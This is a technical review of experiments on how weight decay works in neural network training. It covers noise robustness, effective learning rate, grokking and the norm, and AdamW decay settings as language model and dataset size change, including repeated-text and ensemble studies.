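Weight decay can make a network robust to noisy inputs without any noise in training. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for deep linear networks that reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements. Suppose the signals vary in only r of d dimensions and the test inputs contain noise of standard deviation s. With suitable weight decay and a wide enough network, the error can come close to s√r. Without decay, a network that fits the training data well can have an error of nearly s√d, which is about ten times as large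 when r = 10 and d = 1,000. Decay again helps by removing weights that the training data do not determine. A network's robustness to noisy inputs therefore does not show that it was trained with noise or a Jacobian penalty.

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) tested training with noise on larger image classifiers. They alternated five passes through the clean training data with one noisy pass, and limited the size of the noisy updates. The test sets included images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes in weather. The table shows the percentage error without and with Gaussian noise in training.

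| Model and dataset | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.7 → 24.9 | 52.6 → 47.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 25.8 → 25.5 | 89.1 → 88.2 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 20.1 → 19.5 | 69.5 → 66.1 |

As the explanation predicts, noise helped more on corrupted images than on clean ones. When Wiemann and colleagues left out the corruptions that consist of noise, training with noise still reduced the error on CIFAR-100 by 3.9 percentage points, so the networks had learned more than how to handle the noise they trained on. But AugMix, which trains on more varied alterations of the images, reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images much further, to 36.9%. Adding independent noise to each pixel evidently helps less than making more realistic changes to an image.

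On CIFAR-100, making the noisy updates five times their standard size reduced the error on corrupted images from 47.5% to 43.5% but raised the error on clean images from 24.9% to 26.9%. The best noise level therefore depends on which images the network will be used on, as it did in the linear calculation with noisy test inputs.

Wiemann and colleagues describe Gaussian noise as a penalty on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. This curvature already contains the squared Jacobian, so the lack of a separate Jacobian term in their description does not contradict Bishop. They attribute the gains on clean images mainly to noisy passes helping the optimiser escape poor solutions, rather than to this penalty.

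Their CIFAR-100 and vision transformer baselines used AdamW, which includes weight decay, so adding noise improved networks already trained with weight decay. They tuned the learning rate but not the decay strength, and better-tuned decay might have achieved some of the same gains.

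## Training experiments that separate weight norm from training dynamics

Weight decay makes the weights smaller, but it also changes how fast a network learns and how noisy its gradients are late in training. Comparing runs with and without decay cannot show which of these effects lowers the test error, so several groups have held one fixed while varying another.

### Copying weight norms between runs

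In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet32, an image classifier with batch normalisation in every layer except the last, on CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.61% to 77.73% with stochastic gradient descent, and from 73.60% to 77.40% with Adam. They then applied decay to only some layers. Decaying the last layer made little difference, and most of the gain came from decaying the normalised layers, where the length of the weight vector doesn't affect the function the network computes.

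In those layers, decay does change the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖². Without decay, the weights grew and the first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold within 50 epochs (passes through the training data), which corresponds to a weight norm about 3.2 times as large. With decay, that rate stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts in η.

To test whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each normalised layer to the norm it had at the same epoch of the run with decay. The only effect of rescaling is that the next steps change the weights' direction more. It leaves the predictions unchanged, so it can't make the function simpler, less sensitive to its inputs or more probable under a prior. The rescaled network recovered almost all of the gain from decay, and adding decay to the last layer recovered the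 rest.

This is strong evidence that, in normalised layers, decay works mainly by keeping the effective learning rate high. A learning rate that rose to offset the growth of the weights should work equally well. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that the rate matters, but they rely on earlier studies for their view that a higher rate helps by adding gradient noise.

### Replacing decay with a fixed norm

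In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi removed decay altogether. With AdamW, ignoring momentum, each step changes every weight by about η. For a neuron with C incoming weights, this adds about η²C to the squared length of the weight vector, while decay of a fraction δ removes about 2δ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖² = η²C/(2δ).

At that length, each step turns the vector by about √(2δ) radians, regardless of gradient size. Momentum reduces the angle by a constant factor. The researchers built a version of AdamW that keeps each neuron's weight vector at its initial length and turns it by this angle on average. The table compares this version with ordinary AdamW. The first two rows give accuracy and the third gives BLEU, a score for translation quality.

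| Task | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, same settings | Fixed length, lightly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% | – |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| German–English translation | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 34.7 |

Controlling the angle was enough to recover the benefit of decay. In the translation task, the original decay was too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium during training, so the equilibrium angle was far too small until the researchers adjusted it.

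They also tested their explanation for why Adam with an L2 penalty performs worse than AdamW. In a ResNet-18 trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, the weights of different layers rotated at rates that differed by a factor of about 30, whereas under AdamW the rates were similar. Making the rates equal roughly closed the accuracy gap of about half a percentage point. Deliberately making them unequal also reduced accuracy, even after retuning.

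The fixed-length results are harder to interpret for transformers, which are not fully scale-invariant. In a layer without normalisation, fixing the length of the weights is itself a norm constraint, unless the layer has a separate adjustable scale. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay is unnecessary, but not that weight size is irrelevant in every layer.

### Input sensitivity under K-FAC

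The second mechanism that Zhang and colleagues identified is closer to the input-noise explanation. In networks without normalisation, they compared stochastic gradient descent with the K-FAC optimiser, under which weight decay acts approximately as a penalty on the input Jacobian. The table shows the effect of adding weight decay, with accuracy gains given for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Optimiser | Fall in squared input Jacobian | Gain in test accuracy |
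|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Stochastic gradient descent | 4-fold | 1.7 points |
| VGG16 | K-FAC | 10-fold | 6.0 points |
| ResNet32 | Stochastic gradient descent | 2.6-fold | 1.2 points |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 33-fold | 5.4 points |

The optimiser that reduced sensitivity more also had the larger gain in accuracy. Across a larger set of networks that fitted their training data perfectly, those with smaller input Jacobians tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Both results agree with the input-noise explanation.

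But Zhang and colleagues did not hold sensitivity fixed or penalise it directly, so they found only a correlation. They also showed that, in a ReLU network without biases, an exact version of the K-FAC penalty is proportional to the average squared output. Decay under K-FAC may therefore help by making the outputs less extreme. This is the same as reducing the input Jacobian in their linear case, but the two can differ in a nonlinear network.

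### Same loss and norm, different test error

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained ResNet18 image classifiers with a large or a small learning rate, then lowered the rate to the same value in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so with the same penalised loss, but those that had started with a large learning rate had the lowest test error.

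This is a problem for the Bayesian and norm-constraint explanations, because networks with the same penalised loss are equally probable under the Gaussian prior, and a limit on the norm does not distinguish between them either. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that the norm of the trained network is inconsequential. But the experiment did not vary the norm while holding everything else fixed, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that the norm alone does not determine test error.

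Their own explanation starts with cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its weights, which makes its predictions more confident. The gradients then shrink, and so does the noise in stochastic gradient descent. With two classes, for example, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is about 0.12 when the correct class leads by 2 and 0.002 when it leads by 6. Weight decay stops the weights from growing and, with a large learning rate, holds the training loss above zero, so the noise persists.

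D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts as a further penalty. They propose that the network's outputs, averaged over the later part of training, match those of a network at a stationary point of

penalised loss + ησ²‖J‖²,

where σ is the typical slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and J is the parameter Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Noisy steps move the weights at random, and the outputs change more when these derivatives are large.

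Bishop's penalty uses the input Jacobian instead, which can behave very differently from the parameter Jacobian. In linear regression, the input Jacobian is w, while the parameter Jacobian is x, which training cannot change. For the two-layer example f(x) = w₁w₂x with x = 1, the squared input Jacobian is (w₁w₂)², while the squared parameter Jacobian is w₁² + w₂², so in this example the penalty that D'Angelo and colleagues propose is an L2 penalty.

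### Evidence for and against the noise conjecture

To test the conjecture, D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet with many combinations of learning rate and decay strength. They measured running averages of the weights, which remove much of the noise. Combinations that shrank the weights by the same fraction per step had similar test errors, and the best fraction was about 0.5%. As this fraction rose, the parameter Jacobian kept shrinking, but test error fell and then rose again, which fits the idea that a penalty can be too strong.

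AdamW complicates this pattern. When Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with it, accuracy varied considerably even when decay removed the same fraction of each weight per step. Decay did not apply to the biases, so a higher learning rate made them change faster relative to the weights.

On CIFAR-10, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay with λ = 0.00075 cut the test error from 13% to 9% at a learning rate of 0.15. At a rate of 0.001, the error was 33% without decay and 34% with it. Decay may have had too little time to act at the lower rate, because the amount it removes per step depends on the learning rate. Decay alone would shrink the weights by 63% in about 4,400 steps at a rate of 0.15, but would take about 670,000 steps to do so at 0.001. The comparison therefore does not establish that decay needs a high learning rate to help.

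D'Angelo and colleagues ran a cleaner test by fixing the norm. They trained a scale-invariant ResNet18 without weight decay and rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step. Test error still depended on the learning rate early in training and was lowest at an intermediate value, even though every run finished at the same low rate. The learning rate can therefore affect generalisation without changing the norm. When they combined weight decay with a large learning rate, training loss also levelled off above zero in VGG without batch normalisation, so this part of their account does not require scale invariance.

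One result goes against the conjecture. When the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, the ranking reversed, with larger initial learning rates now giving larger parameter Jacobians. The researchers suggest that changing the learning rate and removing decay also changed the noise, and hence the penalty. This gap is serious because lowering the learning rate is a common way to finish training.

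In another experiment, they trained ResNet18 for a fixed number of steps on between 10,000 and 5 million CIFAR-style images. With the smallest dataset, training used each image about 500 times, and weight decay lowered test error without preventing a perfect fit to the training data. With the largest, training used each image once and there was no generalisation gap to reduce. Decay still helped slightly, so the benefit must have come from better optimisation.

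### Stability without gradient noise

Weight decay can also reduce the parameter Jacobian when there is no gradient noise. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. They tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space.

Along a direction with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the weights overshoot by more each time if h exceeds 2/η. Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit. The loss then starts to rise and fall from step to step but still declines overall. An L2 penalty adds 2λ to every curvature, so it should lower the limit on the sharpness of the data loss only from 2/η to 2/η − 2λ.

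Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every network. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations once sharpness reached the limit. In a two-layer fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, the expected limit was 99.98, but sharpness settled near 80. Training still showed the usual oscillations, so it remained at the edge of stability despite the lower sharpness.

Saether and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the decay. Gradient steps on the data loss tend to raise sharpness, while decay pulls the weights towards zero, which lowers sharpness if sharpness increases with the weight norm. When decay has the larger effect, sharpness stops rising before it reaches the usual limit. In their measurements, this happened in the fully connected network but not in the convolutional one.

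With squared loss and small training errors, sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ/n, up to a constant set by the loss scaling. Saether and colleagues found that this eigenvalue also fell as decay increased. A smaller parameter Jacobian is not sufficient evidence for the noise mechanism, because shrinking the weights of an unnormalised network can reduce it directly. They report that stronger decay did not harm test loss, but they did not show that lower sharpness improved it. They tested only small networks.

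### The rank of the weight matrices

David Yunis's 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measures the effective rank of weight matrices, which is the entropy of a matrix's singular values after dividing them by their sum. Four equal singular values give 1.39, while values of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.79. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank, so this measure can reveal changes that are independent of the overall norm.

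Yunis varied weight decay in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The effective rank of the weight matrices generally fell during training even with ordinary settings, and stronger decay made it fall further. Moderate decay could improve performance, but very strong decay made the weights collapse towards zero. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, without retraining, left performance close to that of the full network.

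These results extend the low-rank effect proved for products of matrices to larger nonlinear networks. They suggest that decay changes which functions a network learns, as well as how quickly it learns them. But Yunis did not hold rank fixed while varying decay, and lower rank was only roughly associated with better generalisation. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from rank.

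### Generalisation that arrives late

Small arithmetic tasks make the role of the norm easier to study. A typical task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p, after training on a fraction of the p² possible pairs. Some networks fit the training pairs quickly but fail on the rest for a long time, and then improve suddenly. Researchers call this grokking.

The usual explanation is that the network first memorises the training pairs, which requires large weights, and that weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network moves to a general rule that fits the same pairs with a smaller norm. If this is right, decay helps by selecting low-norm solutions, as in the norm-constraint explanation.

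Some recent studies agree that weight decay matters a great deal. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters learned addition mod 10 from 80% of the pairs. It generalised in 20% of runs without decay, 27% with a decay setting of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that decay was the main influence and that only a narrow range of strengths worked well. In that study, five configurations generalised at a similar root-mean-square weight of about 0.022, although networks with one activation function took 6.9 times as long as those with another to reach nearly the same value. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), decay acts as a threshold for forming the periodic representation of numbers that two-layer networks use for modular addition.

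Other runs show that networks can generalise without decay. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network without decay on 80% of the pairs, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that generalisation comes from learning symmetries of the task, such as a + b = b + a, and that decay mainly simplifies the representation afterwards. Yunis's network also generalised without decay when trained on 90% of the data, and effective rank fell at the same time. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which delayed generalisation can persist without decay. In that model, regularisation affects how long the delay lasts, or whether the model can reach a given test error at all.

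The large training fractions may explain part of the disagreement. If 80% of the pairs are in the training set, about 80% of the unseen pairs with a ≠ b also appear there in the opposite order. The successful runs without decay are therefore weak evidence of what happens when data are scarce.

### Holding the norm fixed

Most of these studies recorded the weight norm without controlling it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) both recorded and controlled it. In runs that let the norm vary freely, networks learning addition mod 59 reached 90% test accuracy at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. In runs with stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalise by a factor of seven, but the networks still generalised at a norm of about 49.

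They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value. The networks generalised at every norm tested, so none of these norms acted as a hard limit, but larger norms delayed generalisation. Raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time to generalise, and in an attention network without normalisation it increased that time about 4.5-fold. A single rescaling during training had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

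Under AdamW, weights that are 10% longer change direction about 10% more slowly, which seems too small an effect to explain a doubling. Truong and colleagues found that the learning rate changed the time only about twofold over the range they tested, while the norm changed it about nineteenfold. The norm therefore appears to have an effect beyond slowing changes in direction in these networks, where it affects the size of the outputs. Layer normalisation altered the effect, as scale invariance would predict.

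This gives the norm a causal role in how soon a network generalises, which is different from limiting its capacity. A network held at a larger norm still found a solution that generalised, but later. If training had stopped early, the larger norm would have appeared to prevent generalisation. Truong and colleagues found a less complete pattern on another task, computing whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of ones, so the exponential delay may not be general.

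### Where a prior or constraint could still matter

The evidence for the effective-learning-rate explanation is strongest in normalised layers, and it does not rule out the prior or norm-constraint explanations in other layers. In most layers without normalisation, rescaling the weights changes the outputs, so copying norms between runs cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of weight size.

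When Zhang and colleagues trained normalised networks on CIFAR-100 with K-FAC, decaying the last layer, which has no normalisation, helped most. This was the reverse of the result with stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They interpret decay under K-FAC as a constraint on the network's capacity. Decaying the normalised layers also helped, because it kept the weights small enough for K-FAC to use its curvature estimates. K-FAC adds a constant to these estimates to keep its steps stable, and the constant outweighs them when the weights are large.

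The Bayesian explanation can also accommodate part of the result from D'Angelo and colleagues. The posterior probability of the region around a network depends on the network's penalised loss and on how far its weights can move before the fit gets worse. The weights can usually move further when the parameter Jacobian is smaller. If gradient noise does favour small parameter Jacobians, it favours some of the same networks as averaging over the posterior would. This supports using the Gaussian prior only for posterior averaging, since the MAP estimate ignores the size of the region.

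Training dynamics can act as a weight penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates such penalties from the training-loss gradient that remains when training stops. If the final weights minimised an L2-penalised loss, that gradient would be −2λw. For early stopping in linear regression, the method recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts, which weakens as training continues. The method was less successful for dropout in networks that classify handwritten digits. The best-fitting L2 penalty accounted for little of the remaining gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

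## Sweeps of weight decay across model and dataset size

The three explanations make different predictions about how the best penalty strength changes with the number of examples and weights. A hyperparameter sweep, which trains the same kind of model many times with different settings, can test these predictions directly. Most large sweeps use AdamW, which removes a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, where η is the learning rate. In this section, λ means this weight decay setting, which has no exact conversion to an L2 penalty strength because AdamW rescales the gradients.

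### Weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, start from the AdamW update. If u is the rescaled gradient at the current step, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu.

With T = 1/(ηλ), this is the same as

w ← (1 − 1/T)w + (1/T)(−u/λ),

so the weights are an exponential moving average of the past values of −u/λ. A gradient from k steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−k/T). If η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, T is 10,000 steps. A gradient from 10,000 steps ago then counts 37% as much as the newest one, and a gradient from 30,000 steps ago counts 5% as much.

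Wang and Aitchison proved that only two things matter for a fully scale-invariant network: the averaging time T, and the initial learning rate relative to the size of the initial weights. Doubling the learning rate and the initial weights, while halving λ and the small constant that AdamW adds for numerical stability, makes every weight twice as large throughout training. The network still computes the same function at every step.

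Wang and Aitchison's main hypothesis is that the best averaging time, measured in epochs, hardly changes with the size of the dataset. One epoch takes n/B steps, where B is the batch size, so an averaging time of E epochs requires

λ = B/(ηnE).

With η and B fixed, the best λ should therefore fall as 1/n, which is also what the Bayesian formula predicts.

### More data

Wang and Aitchison trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet subsets of 80,000 to 1.28 million images. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best averaging time in epochs stayed fairly stable. They saw the same pattern in a 124-million-parameter language model trained for about four epochs on a quarter, half and all of a text collection, though they ran each setting only once.

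In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate, λ and the number of epochs for five language models on up to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The averaging times below are calculated from the peak learning rates and the batch size of about 262,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Best λ, 100M tokens | Best λ, 200M tokens | Best λ, 400M tokens | Averaging time in epochs, 100M and 400M tokens |
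|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72M | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| 140M | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| 257M | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 and 1.6 |
| 664M | 0.001 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 and 0.8 |
| 1.4B | 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

With four times as much text, the best λ fell fourfold for four of the models and twofold for the fifth. This is close to 1/n, given that neighbouring values in the search differed by a factor of two. The best number of epochs also doubled, so training took eight times as many steps. If the best averaging time were a fixed fraction of the training run, λ should have fallen eightfold. The results fit better with an averaging time that is a fixed number of epochs, which would make λ fall fourfold.

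If the amount of input noise were fixed, the best λ would be the same at every n, so these sweeps are evidence against the input-noise explanation. A norm limit can explain a fall in λ, but it does not predict the rate.

### Wider networks and the Gaussian prior

Wang and Aitchison also varied width, the number of units in each layer. They followed the μP rule, which makes the learning rate proportional to 1/width so that one step changes the outputs by about the same amount at any width. With λ fixed, the averaging time then grows with width, so λ must rise in proportion to width to keep it constant.

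They tested this on ResNet-18 at half, normal and double width, and on eight-layer language models 256, 512 and 1,024 units wide. The best λ rose with width roughly as predicted, although one image result suggested a faster rise. Scaling λ also helped μP, which is meant to let users tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. That reuse failed for image classifiers trained with AdamW and a fixed λ, but worked much better when λ rose with width.

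A Gaussian prior can predict the same pattern. With cross-entropy loss, a prior variance of τ² corresponds to an L2 penalty strength of 1/(2nτ²). If τ² shrinks as 1/width, which keeps the typical size of a unit's total input the same in wider networks, the penalty strength is proportional to width/n. Wang and Aitchison do not make this comparison, which is inferred from the Bayesian formula and treats AdamW's λ as if it were an L2 penalty strength.

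These sweeps cannot distinguish the two accounts, because the learning rate η always fell as width rose and both accounts then predict the same λ. λ rises with width because the learning rate falls under the moving-average account, and because the prior variance falls under the Bayesian account. A better test would vary the learning rate while keeping width, batch size and n fixed. The best λ should then be proportional to 1/η if the averaging time matters, and should not change if λ expresses a prior.

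Wang and Aitchison cite earlier language-model runs that come close to this test. In those runs, the final loss depended much less on the learning rate η when ηλ was fixed than when λ was fixed. This supports using the moving-average account to set λ, but it does not explain why averaging over about one epoch should give good predictions.

From Xu and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, width rose fourfold and the best learning rate fell tenfold. The best λ rose eightfold, which is between the fourfold rise that the prior predicts and the tenfold rise that a constant averaging time predicts. The larger models also had more layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

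The size of the trained weights does not show whether the Bayesian account is correct either. Under AdamW, the weights scale roughly as 1/λ, so they scale as 1/width if λ is proportional to width. Weights drawn from the prior would typically shrink only as 1/√width. This mismatch does not refute the Bayesian account, because a MAP network can have much smaller weights than a draw from its prior.

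### One pass over fresh text

Developers often train large language models on so much text that the model sees each passage only once. The loss on each new batch then estimates the test loss, and there is almost no generalisation gap for a penalty to close. D'Angelo and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a gap close to zero even without weight decay.

Weight decay with λ at 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final loss, although the loss was higher than without decay for much of training. An L2 penalty in the loss gave a similar benefit, and decay also helped when D'Angelo and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

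They attribute the benefit to a higher effective learning rate, which under Adam is about η/‖w‖. For least squares with a constant learning rate, the excess error after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ηv,

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the optimum, μ a lower bound on the curvature of the loss and v the variance of the gradient noise. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster but enlarges the second. When the schedule lowers the rate near the end of training, the noise subsides and the faster early progress becomes visible.

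To test this explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay, adjusting the learning rate to keep η/‖w‖ the same as in a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout training, so in this experiment the model got the full benefit of decay without a penalty or small weights. This result is stronger evidence than the missing generalisation gap, because a good prior would also lower the loss on fresh text.

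The match held only at 32-bit precision. With the smaller bfloat16 format, which keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23, the runs without decay diverged. When D'Angelo and colleagues also trained models on longer passages in bfloat16 with a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged, while decay kept training stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed training.

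A single pass can still leave some overfitting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, compared a trained one-billion-parameter model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. The gap shrank steadily as λ increased. The best λ for new text was 0.6 with 20 tokens per parameter. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0, which is roughly what the 1/n rule predicts for seven times as much text.

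### Repeated text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens. At the usual λ of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss on new text rise. Even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

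They then tuned λ as well. The last column below follows from the learning rate and λ.

| Parameters | Epochs | Learning rate | Best λ | Averaging time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 417 |
| 300M | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 208 |
| 600M | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 312 |
| 1.4B | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 312 |

The best weight decay values were 8 to 32 times the usual one, and with them larger models always did better. This resembles the result for ridge regression, where the best penalty removes the peak in test error. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to an unlimited number of parameters and estimate a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual decay. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.3 times as much text to reach 3.43.

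Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition separately from the other effects of decay. They trained hundreds of language models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted a formula for the loss after a single pass, in which the loss falls towards a floor as the model and dataset grow. For repeated text, they added an overfitting term, which in its simplest form is

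P × (number of extra epochs) × (parameters per unique token).

| λ | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss floor for a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70% but raised the loss floor. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 800 million tokens, all of them new, the fitted formulas predict that this change raises the loss slightly, from 3.27 to 3.32. If training instead makes eight passes over 100 million tokens, the most detailed formulas predict that it lowers the loss from 3.52 to 3.43.

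Lovelace and colleagues checked such predictions by training models chosen with their formula for each λ. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest computing budget they tried, perplexity on new text was 23.1 at λ = 0.1 and 20.3 at λ = 1.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The best λ rose with the computing budget and was higher when text was scarcer. When they repeated the study at λ = 0.1 on a more heavily filtered dataset, the overfitting coefficient changed by only 5%.

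The single-pass results of Lovelace and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who found that the best values of λ were between 0.5 and 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter. But the effect of λ depends on the learning rate and batch size, so values from different studies are not directly comparable. Lovelace and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every model and every λ. Retuning it might have changed how much strong decay hurt in a single pass and how much it helped on repeated text.

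### Is decay ever an explicit regulariser?

In their abstract, D'Angelo and colleagues say that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the training dynamics. In their conclusion, they say only that it is "seldom valuable" in that role. They trained their language models for close to a single pass over the text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Their evidence on repeated data came from the image experiments.

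If a regulariser is anything that reduces overfitting, the results with repeated text contradict the stronger claim. Weight decay reduced the harm from training on the same text again. This benefit cannot be a general improvement in optimisation, because decay made the single-pass loss worse in the experiments of Lovelace and colleagues.

But D'Angelo and colleagues may mean that decay helps in some way other than making the model minimise a penalised loss. The repeated-text studies do not test this, because none of them included a run without decay at a matched effective learning rate. Making that comparison over 16 epochs would show whether a suitable learning rate alone can prevent overfitting.

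Strong decay may also limit memorisation by shortening the moving average of updates that makes up the weights. For the largest model Xu and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens, the best λ gives an averaging time of 0.8 epochs, so the weights lose most of the contribution of earlier passes through the data. At the same learning rate, the usual λ of 0.1 would give 26 epochs, longer than the whole 16-epoch run, so those contributions would accumulate. No one has tested this effect separately from the reduction in weight size.

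Strong decay does not help every model that sees repeated data. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing three-billion-parameter model on four billion tokens of mathematical text and found that weight decay did not help. A possible Bayesian explanation is that, after the first round of training, a sensible prior would centre on the existing weights, but decay pulls them towards zero.

### Ensembles

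Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same 200 million tokens with different random starting weights and data orders, then averaged their logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For models with 300 million parameters, they estimate that the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grows. This is lower than the limit of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size.

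These models used the settings that were best for a single model. When Kim and colleagues halved λ and doubled the number of epochs, as a rule of thumb, the estimated limit fell further, to 3.27. Because they changed both settings, the improvement can't be attributed to weaker decay alone.

One reading is that averaging, like the penalty, reduces variance, so less penalty is needed. Averaging reduces the variance that comes from random starting weights and data order, and unlike a penalty it adds no bias in doing so. In the earlier ridge example with 50 weights, the expected squared error was (λ² + 0.5)/(1 + λ)², where the 0.5 came from variance, and the best penalty strength was 0.5. If averaging could remove half of that variance, the error would be (λ² + 0.25)/(1 + λ)² and the best strength would fall to 0.25. The best strength would stay above zero because the models in an ensemble share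 the same training data, and averaging cannot remove the errors that come from it.

The Bayesian explanation has more difficulty with this change, because a belief about the weights should not depend on how many models the user plans to average. However, an ensemble is closer to an average over the posterior than to a MAP estimate, and the long sampling runs showed that the best prior variance can differ between the two. Posterior samples also tend to have larger weights than the MAP network, which is consistent with weaker decay for each model. But the Bayesian account did not predict the change, and separately trained networks are not samples from the posterior.

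Kim and colleagues suggest that models which overfit more may learn different features of the data, so their average contains more information. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. A network of this size can therefore represent a much better function than the one it learned from the original text with weight decay.

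### Masking noise and diffusion language models

An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it, while a masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier studies found that diffusion models do better when text is scarce, but those studies used a λ of 0.1 for both types. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with stronger decay, and also tried hiding tokens from an ordinary model. The table gives the loss on new text.

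| Model and decay | 140M parameters | 257M parameters | 664M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, strong decay and masking | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With strong decay, the diffusion models lost their advantage, which suggests that much of the earlier difference came from weak decay in the ordinary models. This does not show that ordinary models are better, because the figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on their true loss.

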